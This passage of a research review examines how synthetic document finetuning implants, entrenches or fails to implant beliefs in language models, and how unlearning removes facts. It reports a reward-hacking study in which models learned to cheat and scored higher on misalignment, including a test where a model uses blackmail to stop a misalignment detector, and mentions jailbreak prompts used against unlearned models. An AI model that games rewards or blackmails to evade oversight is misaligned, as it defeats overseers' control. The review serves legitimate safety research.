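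In the repeated-statement runs, when the model could no longer answer any question about a fact, most of its wrong answers came from newer implants intruding rather than old knowledge returning. Of these 327 wrong answers, 225 (68.8%) contained material from a fact written later in the sequence. The original model had answered only 4% of the questions correctly, so for nearly every fact, training had to overcome either an existing belief or ignorance. If the displaced beliefs were returning, we'd expect the model to go back to statements such as "metals melt when heated".

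There were 54 of these completely forgotten cases, counting each fact separately for each random seed. For each, the researchers measured the log-probability that the model gave to a sentence stating the fact, and calculated

share of gain retained = (value at the end − value before training) / (value just after writing the fact − value before training).

For example, if writing the fact raised the log-probability from −60 to −20 and later training lowered it to −32.4, the model would have retained 27.6/40, or 69%, of the gain, which was the median across the 54 cases. The model no longer used these facts but still assigned the sentences much higher probability than before the facts were written in.

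This is only indirect evidence that the facts were still there. O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the answers, and twenty rounds of training on short statements of invented facts might make all such statements more likely. If the traces are real, they weaken the common inference that an old belief must have been deeply entrenched if it left traces in an SDF model. A minor fact about an imaginary metal, with hardly any beliefs depending on it, apparently left traces that survived as many as nineteen further writes.

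### What a new belief does to later learning

A model can also keep stating an implanted belief after later training without the belief influencing what it learns. In Jose and Stastny's reward-hacking experiment, the model endorsed the documents' favourable view of cheating but still became misaligned when reinforcement learning taught it to cheat.

All four runs that began with the documents ended with higher misalignment scores than any of the five that didn't. To test whether this could be chance, Jose and Stastny considered all 126 ways of dividing the nine scores into a group of four and a group of five. Only the actual division produces so large a difference between the group averages, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, the smallest possible with groups of these sizes.

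Part of the gap existed before the reinforcement learning began. One test lets the model use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would detect misalignment. The documents alone raised the misalignment rate on this test from about 0 to about 0.9, and Jose and Stastny can't fully explain why. Without this test, the gap between the groups remains (p = 0.016), and the effect of learning to cheat is easier to see.

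| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.3 70B | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to cheat increased misalignment about four times as much in the model that had learned to approve of cheating. That model also began cheating sooner, but this doesn't seem to explain the difference, because both groups ended up cheating almost all the time and misalignment stopped rising once they did. When the same reinforcement learning used problems with the loopholes removed, misalignment in the model trained on the documents reached only 0.334.

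The researchers also trained a model on about 19,000 documents, a third as many as in their other experiment, that linked reward hacking with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right. Learning to cheat hadn't made the original model noticeably more consequentialist, so there was no strong existing link to overcome. After training on the documents, the model gave substantially more consequentialist answers when it learned to cheat.

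Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a gap between stated answers and later decisions for much simpler claims. They trained eight models on false documents and tested them with direct questions and in a card game about capital cities. The models gave the false answer to 95.8 to 100% of direct questions, but chose it in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on matching true documents. Their choices could also shift towards the false answer on facts they still answered correctly. Far fewer facts depend on a capital city than on a law of physics, so an implanted belief can affect answers more than actions even when it hasn't displaced anything deeply entrenched.

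### Entrenchment or an older association

Jose and Stastny suggest that SDF, at the scale they used, may be too weak to override what a model learned in pretraining. Their documents contained about 200 million tokens, while pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions. On this account, the link between reward hacking and misalignment survives because the model has seen it so often, not because many other beliefs depend on it.

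The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the link between reward hacking and misalignment is probably strong in both ways. The researchers note that reward hacking may be unusually common in pretraining text and unusually entangled with misalignment in general. They also caution that "new" and "existing" are simplifications, since the documents meant to break the link with misalignment were also creating a new one with helpfulness. They studied only one model and one training environment.

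Neither entrenchment nor repetition easily explains why the documents made the model more misaligned. A belief that merely resisted change should have left the model about as misaligned as if it had never seen them. Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened the association they were meant to break. A sample document makes this plausible. It opens with a boat-racing program that drove in circles to collect points, describes this as a warning, and explains at length how people came to see loopholes as useful instead of threatening. The experiments with disclaimers show that models can absorb a claim from text that rejects it. Similarly, thousands of documents arguing that reward hacking is no longer a sign of misalignment may mainly have taught the model to associate the two.

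Suppose researchers take a model that holds the gravity implant and train it on the true lengths of the planets' years, the heights of tides and the paths of spacecraft, using documents that never mention a law of gravity. If the inverse square law is entrenched, so that the facts that depend on it can restore it, the model should return to that law, and should do so sooner when the training covers more independent kinds of evidence. If the law's strength comes from repetition, these facts should have little effect, and a few documents that state the formula should have much more.

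The failure of egregious implants in direct comparisons is the result so far that looks most like entrenchment. But the evidence covers egregious implants as a class, and they vary widely in how many dependents they have. They all were implausible to the model to begin with.

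## Whether prior plausibility predicts survival better than connectedness

Prior plausibility is the probability the model assigned to the implanted statement before training. If egregious implants fail because they were implausible, then prior plausibility should predict failure better than connectedness does. It is also easier to measure, because a researcher can get it from the model's output probabilities without listing the model's other beliefs.

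### Scoring a claim before training

Slocum and colleagues tried two measures of prior plausibility on their 24 false facts. First, they asked the original model to rate each claim from 1 (inconceivable) through 5 (false but conceivable) to 10 (true). Second, they used a test that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes as a multiple-choice question with two options, one matching the true belief and one the false. They normalised the log-probabilities that the original model gave to the two options and averaged the result for the false option.

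The model's own ratings only weakly predicted an implant's success. The prior log-probability was a much better predictor. On most measures of belief, it accounted for about 60% of the variation in how strongly the finetuned models held the implants (r² near 0.6).

One natural way to write the score, for n questions about a claim, is

s = (1/n) Σ log[p_false / (p_false + p_true)].

Suppose the original model gives 350°F a probability of 0.90 and 450°F a probability of 0.06. The false option's normalised share is 0.06/(0.90 + 0.06), or 0.0625, and its natural logarithm is −2.77. If two more questions give shares of 0.02 and 0.10, their logarithms are −3.91 and −2.30, and the cake implant's score is the average, −2.99. A gravity implant with shares of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.002 would score −5.91. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why ratings might predict survival less well. A model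 could rate both claims 1 out of 10 while assigning one a much lower log-probability than the other.

The two-option format also avoids a problem with scoring whole sentences. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer claims score lower even when they are no less plausible.

### How much weight the figure can bear

With only 24 facts, the r² is uncertain, and its approximate 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. To calculate this, we treat r² as the square of an ordinary correlation, which makes r 0.77. Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], turns this into 1.03, with a standard error of 1/√(24 − 3), or 0.22. The 95% interval for z is 0.60 to 1.46, which we convert back to r². The result is approximate because Slocum and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which keeps the predicted belief rate between 0 and 1, rather than a straight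 line.

The choice of facts probably raised the figure. The researchers picked claims that ranged from quite believable to absurd, and a predictor usually explains more variation when it covers a wide range. Prior plausibility might do worse at separating one egregious claim from another, which is what a test of entrenchment requires.

The claims about events after the knowledge cutoff are a particular problem because the original model already agreed with many of them. These claims have both a high prior and a high belief rate, but training did little to raise the belief rate. A better test of survival would exclude them or predict the change in belief rate instead of its final value.

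### How the amount of training changes the answer

Prior plausibility can predict success only when training is too limited to overwhelm it. When Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000, belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000. By about 10,000 documents, the subtle implants and those about events before the cutoff already scored highly on direct questions, while the egregious implants' scores were still rising.

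We would expect this if documents add a roughly fixed amount to a claim's log-odds, whatever its starting point. The table shows two invented claims under that assumption.

| Added to the log-odds | Claim that starts at 10% | Claim that starts at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 94% | 13% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 96% |

Prior plausibility makes a large difference after a moderate amount of training but little difference after twice as much, so the r² of 0.6 may hold only for training runs of about 40,000 documents. With a few hundred documents, hardly any implanted beliefs would succeed, and with enough documents nearly all of them might, so plausibility would predict little in either case.

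The number of distinct documents matters too, but mainly for implausible claims. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller set of documents for the same number of training steps, the more plausible implants did just as well, but belief in the egregious ones weakened. Belief in one of them, a false claim about an "ignore below" comment, fell from 80% to 50% when the model was trained on 2,000 documents repeatedly instead of 40,000 once. In Apollo's *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, by contrast, repetition often helped. With a fixed budget of about 20.5 million tokens, three passes over the same documents (roughly 3,200 unique ones, averaging about 2,100 tokens each) produced the best recall and the largest changes in behaviour in several experiments. The two findings are compatible if Apollo's implants were fairly plausible.

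The experiment doesn't distinguish between two explanations for why egregious claims need varied documents. An entrenchment theorist could argue that each new document changes another of the beliefs that depend on the one being replaced. The other explanation is that a model learns less from a document it has already memorised, and an implausible claim needs more learning.

Limiting how much the weights can change has a similar effect to limiting the documents. Rank-1 LoRA adapters implanted beliefs much less successfully than the usual rank-64 adapters after one pass over the 40,000 documents, but did well after ten. A failed implant may simply have had too little training, so a comparison between claims has to give each claim the same amount of training and, ideally, repeat the test with several amounts.

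A model may also fail to believe a claim that contradicts none of its existing beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger found that their model, which takes a claim from its prompt, did worse than ordinary SDF in every evaluation on events after the cutoff, even though it had no existing beliefs about them. Because it had no other information about these events, it tended to cite the prompt as its source, which their belief rate counts as a failure. Training on more documents per fact helped only a little. The share of responses that followed an unseen claim without citing the prompt rose from 21% with one document per fact to 28% with 100 and 32% with 500.

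### The old answer and the new one

The prior plausibility of the new answer and the model's confidence in the old one could be separate predictors. In *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?*, Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024) examined both for 2,000 CounterFact edits in each of three older models, GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They measured −log P(new answer) before the edit, which they called "perplexingness", and again afterwards to show how ineffective the edit was. The two measures were positively correlated for all twelve combinations of model and editing method, though the correlations ranged from 0.06 to 0.64. In early tests, they found no significant correlation between the probability of the old answer and the outcome.

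This agrees with the formal theory, in which resistance to a new claim is determined by how implausible it is. However, some correlation is almost guaranteed when the predictor is an answer's probability before an edit and the outcome is its probability afterward. If every edit raised the log-probability by the same amount, the least plausible answers would still end up with the lowest probabilities.

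Ge and colleagues also came close to comparing plausibility with the number of dependents. They built 99 category chains (such as British Shorthair, cat, animal) and edited each at two levels. The specific edit made a British Shorthair a kind of dog, and the abstract edit made a cat a kind of plant. The abstract edit should have more dependents, because it affects what the model ought to believe about every breed of cat.

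With ordinary finetuning and LoRA, prior plausibility predicted success well, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.89, but the abstract edits weren't harder. One-sided tests for greater difficulty gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99, so the abstract edits were slightly easier on average in all six cases. Abstract edits were harder for MEMIT in both GPT-2 models and for ROME in GPT-2 XL, but not for either method in GPT-J. Even where the abstract edits were harder, dependents may not be the reason, because these claims also had lower prior plausibility in all three models.

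For finetuning, plausibility was a better predictor than this rough measure of dependence. But the researchers measured only the probability of the edited answer straight after the edit. If dependent beliefs matter mainly by bringing the old belief back later, this test would miss their effect.

### Facts that resist a claim in the prompt

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) could count how often each fact appeared in their models' training data, which is rarely possible. They trained 12 models on English Wikipedia after marking which people, places and things each passage mentions, including indirect mentions such as "the team". They then took facts that their largest, billion-parameter model had learned and stated a false version of each in the prompt. For example, they wrote "The capital of France is Rome" and then had the model complete "The capital of France is".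 The edit succeeded if the model's completion was "Rome".

Edits succeeded most often when the subject and the original answer had rarely appeared together in training. Early in training, the model accepted 58% to 78% of the false claims, but after about one pass through the data it became much more resistant when the subject and original answer were strongly associated. Facts that the model had alternately got right and wrong during training were easier to edit than those it had answered more consistently.

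Gottesman and colleagues found that edits failed more often when the *false* answer had often appeared with the subject. This would count against the idea that plausible claims are easier to write in if a city often mentioned alongside France in Wikipedia were a more plausible French capital than one rarely mentioned with it. But the study measured how often the names occurred together, not how probable the model rated the false statement. A model trained on a lot of text about France and Rome may have learned many facts that rule out Rome as the French capital, and so may rate the claim as less plausible than one about an obscure town. In that case, connections between beliefs would help make the claim implausible.

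Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, found a similar but weaker pattern in the Pythia models. They measured how far a prompt can sway a model's answer about an entity by the mutual information between the prompt and the answer:

χ = Σ P(c) × KL(P(answer | c, question) ‖ P(answer | question)), summed over contexts c.

The KL term measures how much one context changes the probabilities of the possible answers. The score is zero if no context makes a difference. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the score fell as the entity and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, with a rank correlation of −0.23. The pattern was similar for the entity's number of links in a knowledge graph, and the most connected entities were rarely easy to sway. Du and colleagues didn't test the two predictors against each other.

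Neither study changed the weights, so their results concern resistance to a new claim, not the survival of an implanted belief. Both suggest that a well-rehearsed fact is harder to override, but either the fact's frequency or its connectedness could explain that.

### Why the predictors are hard to separate

Texts tend to repeat a fact that has many dependents, because they mention it when explaining the other facts that depend on it. A book that discusses tides, comets or satellites is likely to mention the law of gravity. Seeing the law stated often makes a model confident of it, and both the repetition and the dependents make its denial seem implausible. Across ordinary facts, the number of dependents, the frequency of statement, the model's confidence and the implausibility of denial would therefore rise together, and each would predict resistance even if only one of them caused it.

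Including all the predictors in one regression, the usual remedy, could give the wrong answer. If dependents make an implant fail *by* making it implausible, holding plausibility fixed will remove their effect from the regression, even though they caused the failure. The regression will look the same if frequency causes the implausibility and dependents merely accompany frequent facts. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by changing the number of dependents and measuring whether plausibility changes.

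The predictors are not always high together, so they can be compared. In the graph that Zhang and colleagues built, for example, ESPN, Dell Technologies and assembly language each had 15 or more facts pointing to them but appeared just once in a sample of 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Connectedness and frequency have a correlation of only 0.41 in that graph, so including both in a regression increases the variance of each estimated effect by about 20%. However, these counts are for entities rather than full statements.

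Counting the dependents of the 24 facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted would be an easy first step, but it would probably settle little. With so few facts, the correlation between number of dependents and survival, after controlling for plausibility, would have to reach about 0.41 to be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 86 facts for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3.

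### Plausibility as a summary of entrenchment, or a rival to it

On one view, prior plausibility predicts survival because it summarises entrenchment. If a claim starts at even odds and the model knows five independent facts that each count 3 to 1 against it, the odds fall to 1 to 243 and the log-probability to about −5.5. Two facts that each count 16 to 1 against it would give almost the same log-probability. Log-probability therefore reflects how strongly each dependent bears on the claim, which a count of links ignores. It also allows for overlap between dependents and leaves out those that the model doesn't connect to the claim. On this view, the r² of 0.6 supports the entrenchment idea, and link counts do worse because they measure entrenchment more crudely.

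The formal theory also ties entrenchment to implausibility, but it leaves open whether dependents are what makes a claim implausible.

On the rival view, a low probability may have nothing to do with dependents. A model that has read "bake at 350°F" in many recipes will give 450°F a low probability even if none of its other beliefs would change. The score also describes the model before training, whereas survival depends on what is left afterwards. Suppose two implants start with the same log-probability, one because the model has memorised a conflicting sentence and the other because a hundred facts contradict it. Training might completely replace the memorised sentence but leave most of the hundred facts in place. Both implants would look equally secure at first, but only the second would be at risk when the model reasoned about the implant or learned more about those facts.

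For now, plausibility is the better predictor of which implants will succeed. It correlates substantially with success after SDF. The clearest evidence for connectedness is the 21-point gap that Ma and colleagues found on reworded prompts, but that result comes from mechanistic edits and may partly reflect popularity. Plausibility doesn't fully explain why implants succeed, though, because we would still need to know what made a claim implausible.

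### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers can control how many facts depend on a belief if they invent the world it describes, which they can't do for a real belief such as the law of gravity. Hase and colleagues have already trained a small model on an artificial world with known dependencies. A version designed for this question might describe 120 minerals, each with a class and 32 other properties. The minerals would be divided into four families of 30. A mineral's class would determine none of its other properties in the first family, 2 in the second, 8 in the third and all 32 in the fourth.

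The experiment would then go as follows.

1. Write an encyclopedia of this world that states every mineral's class equally often, and every property equally often. All the minerals then have the same number of links and the same frequency, and only the number of dependents varies.
2. Train a capable model on the encyclopedia, and check that it has learned the rules that connect classes to properties.
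3. For each mineral, compute the log-probability score for several false classes, each of which would contradict all the properties that depend on the true class.
4. Implant a false class chosen at random in one copy of the model. In another copy, implant a false class whose score falls within a narrow band shared by all 120 minerals.
5. Use the same number of documents for each implant, say 10,000, and never mention the dependent properties in them. Teach some true classes of new minerals in the same way as a control for beliefs that are fragile only because they are new.
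6. Measure belief immediately after training, then test each kind of survival: rewording, indirect use, longer reasoning, challenge and later training.

The random choices show the total effect of dependents when frequency is fixed, and the matched choices show whether any effect remains when plausibility is fixed too.

| Hypothesis | Random false class | False class matched for plausibility |
|---|---|---|
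| Dependents matter only by making a claim implausible | More dependents mean a lower prior score and worse survival | Dependents make no difference |
| Dependents also bring the old belief back after training | More dependents mean worse survival | More dependents still mean worse survival |
| Plausibility matters, but dependents don't affect it | Survival follows the prior score, whatever the number of dependents | Dependents make no difference |

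If dependents have an effect of their own, its size should also vary by test. It should be smallest when researchers only reword the question, larger when the model reasons at length, and largest when a user lists the mineral's other properties or later training repeats them. If implants with more dependents do worse by the same amount on every test, including the one immediately after training, that would suggest the model never fully learned them.

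Researchers would also need to ask the model about the dependent properties after implanting the false class, in case training had changed or destroyed some of them. Matching claims on prior probability should help with this too. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) found that a keyword's probability before training on a new text was the most reliable predictor of how far the word spread into unrelated answers. After learning one passage about the colour vermilion, a model used the word to describe skin, sand and polluted water.

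## Unlearning and the beliefs from which a removed fact can be inferred

Unlearning removes a fact from a model, usually because the fact is private, copyrighted or dangerous. Whoever removes the fact also needs to know which of the model's other beliefs it could be inferred from. Removing the inverse square law alone achieves little, for example, if the model can work it out again from the planets' orbits. This differs from implanting a false belief, where the aim is to find the other beliefs that would have to change with it.

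A removed fact can also return more easily than a belief that was replaced by an implanted one. To overturn the implant, the model has to apply its other knowledge and decide against it. Removal leaves no rival belief to reject, and a person can do the reasoning for the model by asking about each supporting belief in a separate conversation and combining the answers. Evidence that models seldom search their own knowledge for contradictions therefore doesn't show that a removed fact will stay removed.

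### Deep unlearning in a small family

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave this problem a formal definition. Let K be the facts a model knows and R a set of rules for inferring facts from one another. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) is K plus everything that follows from it by the rules. If training removes a set of facts U, it has deeply unlearned a fact k only if

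k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R).

This means that nobody could use the rules to infer k from the facts that remain. If the model no longer states k but k still follows from those facts, the unlearning is superficial.

In their example, the target T is "Camila's child is Wyatt", which follows from who Camila's husband is and who Wyatt's father is. The table adds two more ways to infer it, one through an invented sister, Nora.

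| Inference | Facts it needs |
|---|---|
| Through the mother | M: Wyatt's mother is Camila |
| Through the husband | H: Camila's husband is Xavier; F: Wyatt's father is Xavier |
| Through the sister | S: Wyatt's sister is Nora; N: Nora's mother is Camila |

To block all three inferences, the model has to lose M, one of H and F, and one of S and N, as well as T itself. This gives four minimal sets of facts to remove: {T, M, H, S}, {T, M, H, N}, {T, M, F, S} and {T, M, F, N}. Each is minimal because restoring any fact in it makes the target available again.

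Contraction in the formal theory must also break every derivation of the belief it removes. All four sets are logically permissible, and the agent would use an entrenchment ordering to choose among them. For example, if it holds the belief about Nora's mother (N) less firmly than the one about Wyatt's sister (S), it should give up N and keep S.

Wu and colleagues score an unlearning method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, calculated for the set it came closest to removing in full. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the method kept. Suppose a method removes T, M and H. Its recall is 75% because it removed three of the four facts in {T, M, H, S}, and its accuracy is 100% because it kept F and N. But S and N still imply the target. Any recall below 100% leaves at least one way to infer the target, so a method can score high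 and still fail completely.

### The cost of removing one fact

The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They finetuned four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on these facts, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, with four unlearning methods. To unlearn some of these relationships, the model had to lose more than ten facts. For over half the facts in the dataset, a random search found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove.

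No combination of method and model averaged 80% on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the target text less probable, removed the targets themselves with little other damage. But when Wu and colleagues trained until recall reached at least 80%, the best accuracy for any method was 77%, which means the model lost roughly 160 of the other 690 or so facts when one was removed. Most methods did better on the larger models, perhaps because those models represent the connections between facts better. Biographical facts survived better than family relationships, as one would expect if the damage spreads to similar facts.

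The invented family lets researchers list every inference, but it is an unusual test case. "Wyatt's mother is Camila" and "Camila's child is Wyatt" imply each other, so each fact both supports and depends on the other. Outside families and logic puzzles, supporting facts often make another fact likely without proving it.

### Supporters that make a fact likely

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, dropped the fixed rules and used real facts from YAGO3-10, a database built mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata. For each of two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they chose 200 target facts already encoded in the model. After unlearning, they looked for chains of up to three facts connecting each target's subject to its object, asked the model whether each fact in the chains was true, and kept those it still affirmed with reasonable confidence. A stronger model then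 rated from 0 to 5 how well it could infer the target from those facts and the unlearned model's confidence in them.

One target fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. The researchers measured the model's uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when the model is sure of its answer and 1 when it is split evenly between two answers. Unlearning raised the entropy for this fact from 0.25 to 1.13, so the fact appeared to be gone. But the model still affirmed that B+H Architects is known for Brookfield Office Properties (entropy 0.51) and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place (entropy 0.44). The judge inferred the target fact from these two. They make it a good guess but don't prove it, since the owner could have hired another architect for that building.

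Testing only the target fact therefore overstates how well unlearning works. In one run on Qwen2.5, inferability fell by 39% when the judge was given only the model's confidence in the target, but by 24% when it was also given the supporting facts. In most runs, including the supporting facts reduced the measured effect by at least a fifth. Unlearning also looked more effective when Wei and colleagues counted only confident answers as knowledge, so the low-confidence answers had been helping the judge infer the target.

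### Why keeping the neighbours keeps the target

Developers want unlearning to leave nearby facts alone, but this is hard to do while also removing the facts that support the target. Wei and colleagues measured locality as the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. They excluded supporting facts from this measure, so a method could remove all of them and still score 100%. In the experiments, however, supporting facts and other nearby facts mostly survived or disappeared together. On Qwen2.5, the runs that kept more than 80% of the supporting facts lowered the target's inferability by less than 10%. Five runs that kept less than 30% of them lowered it by more than 60%, but they also changed the model's answers on 27% to 42% of the other nearby facts.

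These runs differ in how much they weaken the target fact as well as its supporting facts, so the supporting facts may not account for the whole difference. The trade-off also isn't strict. One run on Llama 3 8B kept only 6% of the supporting facts but 94% of the neighbouring answers, and lowered inferability by 59%. Part of the trade-off comes from crude methods that damage whatever is near the target, and better methods could reduce that part. The rest is unavoidable because developers want to keep some of the supporting facts. For example, a model needs to know something about who owns Brookfield Place to be useful on Toronto's commercial property.

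### Finding the supporting paths and cutting them

If most of the loss comes from crude methods, choosing which supporting beliefs to remove should help. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) developed a three-stage procedure for this called DUMIC. They tested it on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B with facts from the Harry Potter novels. One was that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which can be inferred from their having the same father.

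1. Search. The procedure asks the model for facts about the target's subject, then for facts about each person or thing it names, and so on until it reaches the target's object. A Jacobian lens adds names that appear in the model's activations but not in its answers.
2. Select. A judge model discards paths that don't really support the target, and multiple-choice questions identify which of the remaining facts the model knows.
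3. Sever. An algorithm finds the minimum cut, the cheapest set of facts that breaks every path found. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it.

If each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, the minimum cut resembles contraction guided by entrenchment, but the two can remove different facts. Suppose every path to a target starts with fact A and then continues through either B or C, and the model's confidence is 0.9 in A, 0.5 in B and 0.6 in C. Giving up the weakest fact on each path would remove B and C, with a total weight of 1.1. The minimum cut removes only A, with a weight of 0.9. It adds up losses, which, as Doyle pointed out, a fixed ranking of beliefs can't do.

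The researchers chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. For Qwen, they compared training on the 100 targets alone, on 236 facts (the targets plus the supporters chosen by the minimum cut), and on all 616 targets and supporters that the search had found. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportion by which the model's confidence in the weakest fact has fallen. The results below are for a method that lowers the probability of the unwanted facts while training the model on facts it should keep.

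| Facts removed | Qwen: path score | Qwen: locality | Gemma: path score | Gemma: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all supporters found | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

On Qwen, removing the minimum cut gave most of the benefit of removing every supporter, while removing only a fraction of them. On Gemma it gave much less. Some of the benefit came from training on more examples. When Wang, Niu and colleagues expanded the target-only set to 236 examples, its path score on Qwen rose to 0.716, which left a gap of 0.167, the largest among the five methods they tested. The smallest gap was 0.033.

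When the researchers updated all of Qwen's weights, removing only the target facts accidentally broke many supporting paths, with scores of 0.555 to 0.839. With LoRA, the scores ranged from −0.643 to 0.109, and a negative score means that confidence in the supporting paths rose overall. Whether the beliefs that support a fact remain after its removal therefore depends heavily on the training method.

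The path score is an average, though, and an attacker needs only one surviving path to infer a target. The reference graph contained about 32 supporting paths per target for Qwen. If we read the minimum cut's 0.883 as the share of paths broken, almost four of the 32 survive. The researchers also scored only the paths and didn't test whether anyone could still infer the targets, so the results don't show how many targets could no longer be inferred.

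### Questions that need the removed fact

Another test of a removal is to ask questions that can't easily be answered without the removed fact. Most earlier benchmarks used questions that chain the removed fact to another one. For example, if a model has unlearned which country Louis Joseph was a citizen of, the question might be which continent that country is on. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added five other logical structures, including questions that rule out alternatives and questions that reason backwards from a false consequence. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and measured the proportional drop in accuracy after unlearning.

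The effect of unlearning depended on the structure of the question. One method reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 63.5% on chains, but by only 34.9% on questions that rule out alternatives and 27.6% on those that reason backwards. Another method raised the same model's accuracy on backward reasoning by 43.9%. Testing only chains would give a developer a misleading picture of both methods.

These results are weaker evidence about supporters than they look, because a chain question tests a dependent, which is a consequence of the removed fact. A model that answers "Europe" may still be using the fact that Louis Joseph was French, or it may remember separately that he was European. Knowing that he was European also reveals little about which country he was from. Questions that rule out alternatives come closer to reconstructing the fact, but they supply some of the evidence themselves.

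Qian and colleagues also found a trade-off between removing knowledge and preserving general reasoning ability. On one dataset, the method that was best at removing knowledge from Llama roughly halved the model's score on a reasoning benchmark. Another method preserved 99% of the original score but removed little knowledge.

### Replacing a fact instead of removing it

Unlearning by false replacement teaches the model a false answer in place of the correct one. The model can still answer, but an attacker who gets past its refusals gets false information. Wang and colleagues, who described the SDF pipeline in 2025, tried this on Claude 3.5 Haiku with four topics: making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail and breaking into a high-security biological laboratory. The finetuned models still refused direct requests, but when given a long prompt designed to overcome the refusals,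 they almost always gave the false account.

Finetuning left the models' general abilities about the same. Their score on a standard test of resistance to harmful requests fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90. A second kind of attack worked on the finetuned models but not on the original, though even then the finetuned models gave only false information.

For the two chemical topics, the researchers tested the model on college chemistry questions and found no decline. This is good for ordinary users, but it also means the model has kept much of the background knowledge that an expert might use to notice a wrong answer. The tests measured only what the model said when asked about the topic. Wang and colleagues list as open questions whether someone could find the errors by cross-checking several answers or by giving the model access to outside sources.

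O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, had much less success with false documents. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon, and then tested whether adding misinformation would improve on filtering alone. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite about 24,000 scientific documents in two ways and mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of pretraining. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other changed the text radically and kept referring to school-level cell biology.

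O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that the false documents helped, and the documents often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the removed material. They suggest that the biology-like text helped the models to guess. This is plausible because three other models all answered the same 32% of the test's multiple-choice questions correctly when shown only the options.

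They also suspect that the documents never taught a coherent set of false beliefs, because Claude rewrote each one separately. SDF starts from a single universe context, and Slocum and colleagues found that consistency with it strengthens an implant. Documents with unrelated errors give a model nothing definite to believe. The two experiments also differ in that Wang and colleagues overwrote four narrow topics that the model already knew, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to corrupt a whole field that their models had mostly never learned, and measured the effect with a test that rewards guessing. Their result is a reason to doubt that careless replacement works on a large scale, but it doesn't contradict the smaller demonstration.

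### Return after further training

Further training can also bring back a removed fact. Unlearning methods often suppress knowledge without erasing it, and Qian and colleagues found that much of what their six methods had removed could still be recovered. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether their false replacements survive further training, and they acknowledge that the true information may still be in the weights.

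The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted more than ten times as much further training on the removed subject as models treated with the best existing methods after pretraining. This may be because the filtered models had never learned the facts, or because filtering discards whole documents, including many other facts that would help a model relearn or infer the removed ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The filtered models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, so filtering doesn't protect a model that can search the web.

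### Supporters against dependents as a predictor

Whether a removed fact can be recovered depends on its supporters, since its dependents can bring it back only if they also support it. The risk grows with the number of separate ways to infer the fact, so the number of supporters is a poor measure of it. If twenty inferences all rely on who Camila's husband is, removing that one fact breaks them all, whereas breaking three inferences with nothing in common takes three removals.

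A rough calculation shows how much the number of separate paths could matter. Suppose unlearning breaks each path independently with a probability of 0.883, the minimum cut's score on Qwen. A target with three paths would keep at least one 31% of the time, and a target with 32 paths would keep at least one 98% of the time. Real paths share facts, so the second figure is too high, but a well-supported fact should still be harder to remove than an isolated one.

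The only direct comparison gave the opposite result. Wang, Niu and colleagues ranked their targets by number of supporting paths. The average path score was 0.99 for the top 50, 0.92 for the top 100 and 0.73 for the top 200, so results got worse as they added facts with fewer supporting paths. This isn't a fair test, because the larger sets also required the model to lose more facts at once, and the researchers suspect their search missed more of the paths to the additional targets. The score also averages over paths, so it doesn't show whether any one of them survived.

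None of these studies compared facts that had the same number of dependents but different numbers of supporters, or the reverse. The case that supporters matter therefore rests on logic and on examples such as Brookfield Place, not on a measured correlation. To measure it, researchers could write a new fictional world with one-way rules, so that a fact's supporters and its dependents are different facts. They could then vary the two numbers independently, remove only the target fact, and ask a judge to infer it from the model's remaining answers.

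## Honeypots and false beliefs about the model's own situation

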